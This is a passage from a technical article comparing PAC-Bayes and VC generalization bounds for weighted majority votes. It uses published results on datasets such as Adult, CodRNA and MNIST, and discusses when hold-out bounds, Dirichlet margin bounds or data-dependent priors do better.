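| Fashion-MNIST | 0.587 | 0.586 | 0.211 | 0.130 |

The likely reason is that Bastian and his co-authors count a mistake whenever the wrong labels together have at least half the weight, even though with ten labels the correct one can win with much less. If so, their bounds are valid but pessimistic for the vote people would use in practice, and the bound of 0.159 on MNIST is much further from that vote's error than it appears in the first table.

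### VC bounds for the same stumps

Bastian and colleagues give no VC bounds, but these are easy to calculate for their two-label setting. The voters are fixed, so D is at most the number of voters, which is ten times the number of input variables. The number of examples m is 80% of the dataset. The paper doesn't report training errors, so the calculation uses test errors instead. This makes little difference on the large datasets but is a rough approximation on Haberman, where each test set has only about 60 examples.

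The VC columns below come from this calculation, not from a published table. They apply to the binomial method's votes, which are usually the most accurate. One column uses the classical formula, and the other uses the more conservative form with the factor of 8.

| Dataset | Voters | VC penalty, classical | VC bound, classical | VC bound with the 8 | Binomial bound | Stochastic-vote bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
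| CodRNA | 80 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Svmguide1 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Mushrooms | 220 | 0.42 | 0.43 | above 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Adult | 1,230 | 0.47 | 0.64 | above 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Phishing | 680 | 0.57 | 0.64 | above 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 90 | 0.68 | 0.95 | above 1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Haberman | 30 | 0.70 | 0.96 | above 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Splice | 600 | 0.86 | 0.93 | above 1 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
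| Australian | 140 | 0.89 | above 1 | above 1 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

For Phishing, the calculation uses 11,055 examples. Both papers list 2,456, but their printed bounds only fit the larger number.

The stochastic-vote bound is lower than the VC bound on all nine datasets, even though the vote in the VC column is usually more accurate. The bound for the single drawn vote, which is a fixed classifier like the one the VC bound covers, is also lower than the VC bound on all nine.

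The older PAC-Bayes bounds are not always lower than VC bounds. On CodRNA, the classical VC bound is lower than each of them when both are computed for the vote that the PAC-Bayes method produced: 0.35 versus 0.49 for the factor-two vote, 0.35 versus 0.61 for the second-order vote, and 0.24 versus 0.36 for the binomial vote. With the larger constant, these VC bounds rise to 0.57, 0.56 and 0.45, and only the second-order bound is still higher than the corresponding VC bound. The classical VC bound is also lower than the second-order bound on Haberman and tic-tac-toe, but both bounds are close to or above 1 on these datasets. The two are about equal on Svmguide1.

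Counting the voters overstates D on some of these datasets. Each of Adult's 123 input variables takes only two values, so the ten cutoffs for a variable produce ten copies of the same stump. Including one voter that always gives the same label, at most 124 voters are linearly independent. With this limit, the classical penalty falls from 0.47 to 0.18, and the VC bound for the binomial vote falls from 0.64 to 0.35. The reduced VC bound is lower than all three older PAC-Bayes bounds on Adult, but higher than the stochastic vote's 0.25.

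The same happens with tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares has three possible states and so only two useful cutoffs, which makes D at most 19. The VC bound for the binomial vote falls from 0.95 to 0.65, below the lowest of the older PAC-Bayes bounds, 0.76. Merging the copies could lower the PAC-Bayes bounds too. The binomial one could fall the most because it multiplies the KL divergence by 100, so it is less certain that the VC bound would stay below it than below the other two.

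### Published VC bounds

Leblanc and Germain reported VC bounds in a comparison on 12 of these datasets, with five runs on each. Their partition bound certifies a chosen vote by finding the most even division of its weights. They used ten stumps per input variable on datasets with two labels and forests of 200 trees on datasets with more. For each method, they tried every distribution over weights that the method allows and reported the one with the lowest bound. Test errors are again in brackets.

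| Dataset | Factor two | VC | Partition bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.469 (0.222) | 0.789 (0.172) | 0.232 (0.217) |
| CodRNA | 0.402 (0.120) | 0.388 (0.231) | 0.247 (0.236) |
| Haberman | 0.752 (0.265) | above 1 (0.284) | 0.378 (0.265) |
| Mushrooms | 0.122 (0.048) | 0.591 (0.048) | 0.061 (0.048) |
| Phishing | 0.258 (0.111) | 0.852 (0.111) | 0.249 (0.111) |
| Svmguide1 | 0.174 (0.070) | 0.376 (0.070) | 0.087 (0.070) |
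| Tic-tac-toe | 0.759 (0.304) | above 1 (0.322) | 0.484 (0.304) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.407 (0.171) | 0.403 (0.183) | 0.266 (0.254) |
| MNIST | 0.269 (0.080) | 0.374 (0.158) | 0.236 (0.226) |
| Pendigits | 0.120 (0.025) | 0.527 (0.058) | 0.089 (0.014) |
| Protein | 0.849 (0.349) | 0.734 (0.397) | 0.558 (0.538) |
| Sensorless | 0.168 (0.041) | 0.329 (0.096) | 0.014 (0.004) |

For CodRNA and the five forest datasets, the factor-two column gives twice the bound on the average error of whole votes, rather than the basic bound from single voters, because Gaussian distributions over weights gave the lowest value. This is why MNIST has 0.269 here and 0.472 in the first table.

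The VC bound is lower than the factor-two, second-order and binomial bounds on CodRNA, Protein and, by a hair, Fashion-MNIST.

The comparison puts VC theory at a disadvantage. The VC method trains on a different objective and, unlike the PAC-Bayes methods, needs a validation set. The published VC values fit the classical formula if m is about 40% of each dataset, half of what the stump calculation above uses. For CodRNA, using 80% would reduce the penalty from 0.16 to 0.12. The VC method's vote was also poor, with an error of 23.1%, compared with 12.4% for the binomial method's vote in the other paper. These differences explain why the published VC bound is 0.388 and the calculated one is 0.24.

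On the five forest datasets, however, the published VC values are too low, because the half-space argument covers only two labels. With k labels, a vote is right if the correct label gets more weight than each of the k − 1 wrong ones. Each of these comparisons asks whether the weights lie on one side of a plane, so 2m examples turn into 2m(k − 1) points for the half-spaces to label. A valid penalty is therefore

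√( [D(ln(2m(k − 1)/D) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m ).

This raises the VC bound from 0.403 to about 0.44 on Fashion-MNIST, where it is no longer tighter than the factor-two bound, and from 0.374 to 0.41 on MNIST. On Protein, which has three labels, it rises only to about 0.75 and remains below the older PAC-Bayes bounds.

The PAC-Bayes values for the forests need a smaller correction. Their logarithmic term, taken from the 2021 cross-bounding theorem, is slightly too small, which lowers the bounds by at most about half a percentage point at these sample sizes. Choosing the best of up to three distributions also requires dividing δ among them, which would raise most of the bounds only slightly.

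### When the lowest bound belongs to a single voter

The partition bound is the lowest in every row of the published comparison, but many of the certified classifiers give nearly all the weight to one voter. On Haberman, Mushrooms and Svmguide1, the partition bound is almost exactly half the factor-two bound, and the test errors are identical. For a distribution over single voters, the factor of two drops to one only if one voter has practically all the weight. On these datasets, minimising the factor-two bound had already put the weight on the best stump, and the partition bound then certifies that stump without doubling its error.

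The majority vote also seems to have been close to a single voter on CodRNA, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The partition bounds are half of the factor-two bounds that Bastian and colleagues obtained from single voters, and the test errors are nearly the same as those voters' errors. On MNIST, the partition bound is 0.236, but the near-single tree it applies to makes five times as many mistakes as a good forest.

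Leblanc and Germain also list the partition bound separately for each distribution, which shows how much accuracy the lowest bound costs:

| Dataset | Distribution over single voters | Dirichlet distribution over weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.236 (0.226) | 0.313 (0.043) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.266 (0.254) | 0.448 (0.130) |
| Phishing | 0.249 (0.111) | 0.268 (0.067) |
| Pendigits | 0.106 (0.083) | 0.089 (0.014) |
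| Sensorless | 0.034 (0.029) | 0.014 (0.004) |

On the first three datasets, the Dirichlet version has a higher bound than the version with Gaussian weights, but its vote is much more accurate. On MNIST, its bound is 0.08 higher and it makes four fifths fewer mistakes. On Pendigits and Sensorless, both its bound and its error are lower. On CodRNA, its bound is lower (0.294 against 0.391), but its error is higher (28.4% against 17.1%).

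On five of the 12 datasets, the vote with the lowest partition bound has a test error within one standard deviation of the best method's. On the other seven, choosing the vote with the lowest bound means accepting a larger loss of accuracy.

The density-ratio bound for a single drawn vote can be compared directly with the partition bound, because both apply to a fixed classifier. Across the two papers, the density-ratio bound is lower on eight of the 12 shared datasets, including MNIST (0.160 compared with 0.236) and CodRNA (0.182 compared with 0.247). The partition bound is lower on Adult, Haberman, Svmguide1 and Protein. The guarantees differ slightly, because an unlucky draw of the vote can also make the density-ratio bound fail.

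### The gap between theories and the gap within PAC-Bayes

The stochastic-vote bound differs from the VC bound in several ways, but on the Australian credit data, most of the improvement comes from using any PAC-Bayes bound. The VC bound is above 1, while the two PAC-Bayes bounds are 0.43 (factor-two) and 0.29 (stochastic-vote). The VC penalty alone is 0.89 because there are 140 stumps and only 552 training examples.

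CodRNA is the opposite case, with 80 stumps and nearly 48,000 examples. The older PAC-Bayes bounds range from 0.36 to 0.61, the VC bound for the binomial vote is 0.24, and the stochastic-vote bound is 0.16. The choice among PAC-Bayes bounds matters more here than the choice between the two theories. The stochastic-vote bound exceeds the test error by only 0.03, while the VC bound exceeds it by 0.12. The older PAC-Bayes bounds also have small penalties, and they are loose mostly because they convert the errors of randomly drawn voters into a bound on the vote.

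Comparing bounds on the same vote removes the effect of training. Biggs and colleagues did this for forests of ten trees on ten datasets, including CodRNA, Adult and MNIST. They trained votes by minimising the factor-two bound, the second-order bound, the binomial bound or the doubled bound on stochastic votes, then computed their Dirichlet margin bound for the same weights. The Dirichlet margin bound was lower than the bound used in training in every case, and was usually very close to the bound that a test set would give. When they minimised a version of their own bound instead, the resulting bound was at least as low as any other method's on all ten datasets, with similar test errors.

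The forests in these experiments are too small for PAC-Bayes bounds to have much advantage over VC bounds. With ten voters fixed in advance and 13,000 examples (about 40% of the Adult dataset), the classical VC penalty is only 0.08.

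## When PAC-Bayes loses its advantage

The VC penalty is already small for ten fixed voters, and with enough data it is also small for hundreds, so PAC-Bayes has little to improve on in these cases. In larger votes, a PAC-Bayes bound can be high because some weights are close to zero, because no prior suits the problem, or because minimising the bound made the vote worse. If a hold-out set is available, both kinds of bound may be unnecessary.

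### Few fixed voters and much data

With 100 fixed voters, the VC bound in the running example is 0.35 and the factor-two bound is up to 0.44. More data helps the VC bound more, because the factor-two bound can't fall below twice the voters' average error. If the errors stay the same and the weights are equal, the two bounds meet at these numbers of voters:

| Examples m | Factor-two bound | Voters at which the VC bound equals it |
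|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.433 | 197 |
| 100,000 | 0.411 | 1,670 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.404 | 15,800 |

The number of voters at which the two bounds cross grows almost in proportion to the number of examples, m, because the VC penalty depends mainly on the ratio of voters to examples. For very large samples, the crossing approaches about 1.5% of m.

The voters' average error matters just as much. With 10,000 examples and the vote's training error still at 0.10:

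| Average error of the voters | Factor-two bound | Voters at which the VC bound equals it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.225 | 19 |
| 0.15 | 0.330 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 0.433 | 197 |
| 0.30 | 0.638 | 653 |
| 0.40 | 0.840 | 1,530 |

So VC bounds compare best with PAC-Bayes bounds when weak voters form an accurate majority vote. In the last two rows, the two bounds are equal only at a value above 0.50, where neither guarantees better accuracy than a coin toss on balanced classes. But when voters err 30% of the time, the VC bound is below 0.50 for up to about 300 voters, while the factor-two bound is never below 0.50.

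These crossings are for the classical VC formula. The more conservative form with the factor of 8 lowers the crossing for 10,000 examples and an average error of 0.20 from 197 voters to 17. A tighter PAC-Bayes bound also lowers the crossing. For example, the second-order bound meets the classical VC bound at about 75 voters if the weights are equal.

If twice the voters' average training error is above the VC bound, the factor-two bound will be too, whatever the prior and for any weights that give the same average error. On CodRNA, for example, the VC bound was lower than the factor-two bound. The best remedy is usually a PAC-Bayes bound on whole votes, since it starts from the error of the vote, as the VC bound does. With 100 voters, half of them weighted three times as heavily as the rest, that bound is 0.127. Its KL divergence would have to be about 60 times larger for it to reach the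 VC bound of 0.35.

One can also evaluate both bounds with δ/2 in place of δ and report the lower one, which takes little computation. For 100 voters in the running example, using δ/2 raises the VC bound by about 0.0001 and the factor-two bound by about 0.001.

### Many voters under a Dirichlet posterior

For Dirichlet distributions over weights, the KL divergence grows with the number of voters, and how fast depends on how unequal the weights are. If all prior parameters are 1 and the posterior parameters sum to N, the formula reduces to a sum of separate costs, one for each voter:

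cost(α) = (α − 1)ψ(α) − ln Γ(α).

The penalty is zero at α = 1, 0.14 at α = 1.5, 0.41 at 0.5, 7.1 at 0.1 and 95 at 0.01. For small α it is close to 1/α, so reducing a voter's weight adds far more to the penalty than increasing it does.

Suppose again that half of the voters have larger weights than the other half. The vote's training error is 0.10 on 10,000 examples, and the margins are wide enough for the correction in the Dirichlet margin bound to be negligible. That bound allows any concentration (the sum of the posterior parameters), so the table also gives the cost for the best one:

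| Ratio of the weights | KL per voter, parameters sum to N | KL per voter, best concentration | Bound for 1,000 voters, best concentration | Voters at which it passes the factor-two bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.178 | 11,500 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.261 | 3,300 |
| 99 to 1 | 23 | 2.5 | 0.418 | 1,100 |

One voter can make a PAC-Bayes bound much looser. An equal-weight vote of 1,000 voters has a bound of 0.113. If one voter's parameter falls from 1 to 0.001, the KL divergence rises to 993 and the bound to 0.28. Choosing the best concentration lowers the bound only to about 0.23. If the voter's weight is zero, the divergence is infinite, although dropping one voter in a thousand hardly changes the vote. For distributions over single voters, the same change raises the divergence by only 0.001.

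A KL divergence much larger than the number of voters usually means that some parameters are close to zero. There are several ways to deal with this:

- **Smaller prior parameters.** With a prior parameter β, the cost of a small α is about β/α. Bastian and colleagues use β = 0.5, which halves it. The value has to be fixed in advance.
- **A minimum weight.** Moving a share s of the total weight changes a two-label margin by at most 2s. If half of 1,000 voters have no weight, giving them 10% of the total produces the 9-to-1 case, with a bound of 0.261. No label changes in the running example, because every margin there is at least 0.44 away from zero.
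- **Random draws of voters.** The version of the margin bound that draws k voters needs only the KL divergence between distributions over single voters. If half of the voters have no weight and the rest share it equally, this is ln 2, and with k = 120 the bound is 0.147 for any number of voters.

The last option is the best of the three here, but it relies on wide margins.

### When a hold-out set is available

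Suppose the voters come from half of the 10,000 examples and the other 5,000 are unused. If the vote is already fixed, the hold-out bound is 0.111, while the factor-two bound on the same 5,000 examples is 0.446. A bound on whole votes is also lower than the factor-two bound, at 0.139 for 100 voters with weights in a ratio of three to one.

Lorenzen and colleagues made this comparison on real forests. For a forest trained without the validation set, they computed the hold-out bound and the factor-two bound. The factor-two bound could also use the trees' out-of-bag examples. On Adult, the hold-out bound was 0.169 and the factor-two bound was 0.426. On tic-tac-toe, they were 0.221 and 0.749. They then weakened the trees on two datasets by limiting their depth or by splitting on a single randomly chosen variable, and the hold-out bound remained the lowest throughout.

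The hold-out bound also leaves room to select among several finished votes. For 5,000 examples, the extra factor of 2√m in the PAC-Bayes theorem is 141, so one could choose among 141 votes with a union bound and incur no larger a penalty than PAC-Bayes adds when the weights stay at the prior.

The usual argument for PAC-Bayes is that it can use all the data for both training and the bound, while a hold-out set takes examples away from training. But splitting the data in half does not make the hold-out penalty larger than the PAC-Bayes penalty, except in very small samples. The second argument of the inverse kl is 2·ln(1/δ)/m for a hold-out set of m/2 examples and [KL + ln(2√m/δ)]/m for PAC-Bayes on all m. PAC-Bayes has the smaller one only if

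KL < ln(1/(2δ√m)).

At δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is negative when the sample has more than 100 examples. So for any sample that large, holding out half gives a smaller bound than PAC-Bayes at the same observed error. PAC-Bayes can give the smaller bound only if its vote is more accurate.

With 30 examples and no mistakes, holding out 15 examples gives a bound of 0.181, while PAC-Bayes on all 30 gives 0.164 if the KL divergence is zero. PAC-Bayes loses this advantage once the divergence exceeds 0.6. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong et al., 2021) studies samples of this size, using artificial classification tasks with one input variable so that both the prior and the form of the bound could be tuned over many tasks. Even with this tuning, PAC-Bayes was only competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound, which is the kl version of the hold-out bound, and the sharpest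 test-set bounds gave better guarantees. The paper also derives a limit on how tight a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds can be. When the posterior equals the prior, this limit is the Chernoff test-set bound.

The best argument for PAC-Bayes is that it can use the same examples to improve a vote and to bound its error, whereas a hold-out set only measures the error. With 100 voters and a three-to-one ratio of weights, the learned weights must reduce the vote's error on the 5,000 examples from 0.10 to 0.075 to match the hold-out bound of 0.111. This would be hard to achieve with a forest whose trees are about equally good. With seven voters and a KL divergence of about 2, a reduction to 0.091 is enough. When Wu and colleagues combined seven different kinds of classifiers on the Letter data, learned weights cut the test error from 0.069 to 0.054, so the gain needed here is realistic for a mixed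 set of voters.

Biggs and colleagues similarly suggest using the test examples to train stronger voters, since their bound is often close to a test-set bound. This makes sense when data are scarce and accuracy is still rising with sample size. The test-set bound is the better choice when more data would hardly improve the vote, or when someone needs the lowest possible error bound for a vote that is already trained.

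### When no prior works

All PAC-Bayes bounds so far assume that we can choose a prior that is not too far from the posterior. For some easy learning problems this is impossible. Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, consider thresholds on the whole numbers, which label every number up to some k as −1 and every number above it as +1. This class has VC dimension 1. If one of the thresholds labels every example correctly, fewer than 50 examples are enough to find a threshold with an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however many thresholds there are.

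"A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework" proves a theorem that applies to any learning algorithm that outputs a posterior. For any fixed number of examples and any number K, there is a distribution that some threshold classifies without error, but on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the algorithm's Gibbs error is above 1/4 or the KL divergence between posterior and prior is above K. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

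The proof is easiest to follow for an algorithm that spreads its posterior over thresholds at the training points and favours those with fewer mistakes. Along the number line, the probability of the label +1 changes only at training points, and at one of them it jumps by at least 1/m. If that point moves without changing the order of the sample, the jump moves with it, so each position produces a different posterior. If the point has a huge number of possible positions, a prior chosen before seeing the sample can't be close to most of these posteriors. With n possible inputs, the KL divergence is at least of order ln n/m², apart from smaller factors.

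Other algorithms may behave less regularly, so Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, to find a subset of inputs on which the algorithm behaves in nearly this way. The hard distribution therefore depends on the algorithm. No single distribution is hard for every algorithm, because if the distribution of inputs is known, about 1/ε well-placed thresholds approximate every other threshold, and a uniform prior over them has a KL divergence of at most about ln(1/ε).

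The subset can be far smaller than the full set of inputs, so the theorem only proves that the number of examples must grow at least like log* n. This is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. In base 2, it is only 5 for every 64-bit integer above 65,536. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on n perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

The running example also supports this. A variable stored in 64 bits has at most 2⁶⁴ different cutoffs, so the KL divergence from a uniform prior over them is at most 44.4. For a threshold that makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, the PAC-Bayes bound is then 0.005. The classical VC formula gives 0.039, though VC bounds designed for zero training error are about as low as the PAC-Bayes bound. The same prior, extended to both directions of a stump, works for votes of any number of stumps on that variable,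 even if the data determine the cutoffs. At an average error of 0.20, the factor-two bound for such a vote is at most 0.49.

A typical sign that a PAC-Bayes bound has lost its advantage is an infinite or very large KL divergence for voters with real-valued cutoffs. Rounding the cutoffs to a preset grid fixes this. One can also choose the grid using inputs that are not used to compute the bound, and these inputs don't need labels. With a uniform prior over a hundred cutoffs at the percentiles of such inputs, the KL divergence is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

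*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) gives a theoretical answer by letting the prior depend on the training examples in a restricted way. It pairs each training example with one from an imagined second sample of m examples, as in the proof of the VC bound. The prior may depend on all the pairs, but not on which example in each pair belongs to the training sample.

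This removes the problem with thresholds. Thresholds can label 2m points in only 2m + 1 ways, so the prior needs only one threshold for each labelling. A uniform prior over these gives a KL divergence of at most ln(2m + 1), which is 9.9 for 10,000 examples, no matter how many thresholds exist. For a class of VC dimension d, the divergence is at most about d·ln(2m) if the learner minimises the training error and breaks ties consistently. Grünwald and colleagues show that such a learner always exists. Their bounds therefore recover the classical VC rates and can cover a single classifier without randomisation.

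In later work, Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues extended the approach to any learner that outputs classifiers from a class of bounded VC dimension, provided some classifier in the class is always right. The resulting bounds are non-trivial but weaker than the best possible.

So the failure comes from priors that ignore the data completely, not from using the KL divergence to measure complexity. Although the second sample is imaginary, one can use the real data to calculate an upper limit on the divergence. But the repaired theorem cannot certify a vote of ordinary size, because its constants are too large. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the confidence term alone is about 20 for the general constants in the paper, while a useful bound must be below 1. For votes whose voters come from the data, splitting the sample is still the practical method.

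### When minimising the bound harms the vote

On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, three of the seven methods that Bastian and colleagues compared had a test error of 24.07% in all ten runs. These were both methods for a single drawn vote and the sampled version of the stochastic vote. In this dataset, 7,841 of the 32,561 people earn more than $50,000. A test set of 6,513 people with the same proportions contains 1,568 of them, so a classifier that always predicts the lower income has an error of 24.07%. The three methods almost certainly learned to always predict the lower income, which would explain why their error did not vary despite random splits and starting values. The binomial method, using the same stumps, had a test error of 16.2%.

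Training produced the same predictions as a constant classifier, but with a worse guarantee. This isn't apparent from the certificates alone, which are between 0.267 and 0.273. But a constant prediction can be chosen in advance, so the hold-out bound can be applied to it using the 26,048 training examples, which gives an error bound of 0.247.

This was probably not the lowest value the bound could reach. The exact version of the stochastic method had an average test error of 22.3% with a standard deviation of 3.0, and its average bound was lower, at 0.248. These figures would fit seven runs that ended at the constant prediction and three that reached an error of about 18%. If so, better votes with lower bounds existed, and the search missed them in most runs.

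The size of the penalty supports this reading. A vote with a training error of 16.2% would have a bound below 0.268 unless its KL divergence exceeded about 820, or 0.67 for each of the 1,230 stumps. Only quite unequal weights give a divergence that large. Biggs and colleagues, who had similar trouble training with stumps, suspect that the correction term in their bound pushes the concentration up too strongly.

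Poor local minima are not the only cause, since the factor-two bound itself favours putting most of the weight on a few voters. The relaxation of it that Lorenzen and colleagues minimised is convex in the weights, which makes a failed search less likely, but they still lost accuracy on most of the larger datasets where the forest made mistakes. They also minimised a version of the C-bound:

| Dataset | Test error, equal weights | After minimising factor two | After minimising the C-bound version |
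|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Letters O and Q | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Letters D and O | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| Credit approval | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.144 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.086 |

The C-bound version pairs each tree with a copy that always gives the opposite label. Weight can move only within a pair, so it can't concentrate on a few trees. This prevents the damage, but it also prevents most of the possible gains, because accurate trees all end up with nearly equal weights.

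Comparing the trained vote with two baselines catches most failures of this kind. One baseline is the equal-weight vote of the same voters, and the other always predicts the more common label. If the trained vote is less accurate than either baseline on the training examples, its low bound is no reason to use it. A test error that is identical in every run, or a weight distribution concentrated on a few voters, is also worth investigating.

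The remedy is to choose the weights with a method that gives an accurate vote, then certify the vote with a bound that holds for all weights at once, such as the Dirichlet margin bound. Any available test examples can also be used to bound the vote's error directly. For a single vote, an error of 16.2% on Adult's 6,513 test examples gives a hold-out bound of 0.174, far below the density-ratio method's bound of 0.268 for its constant prediction.
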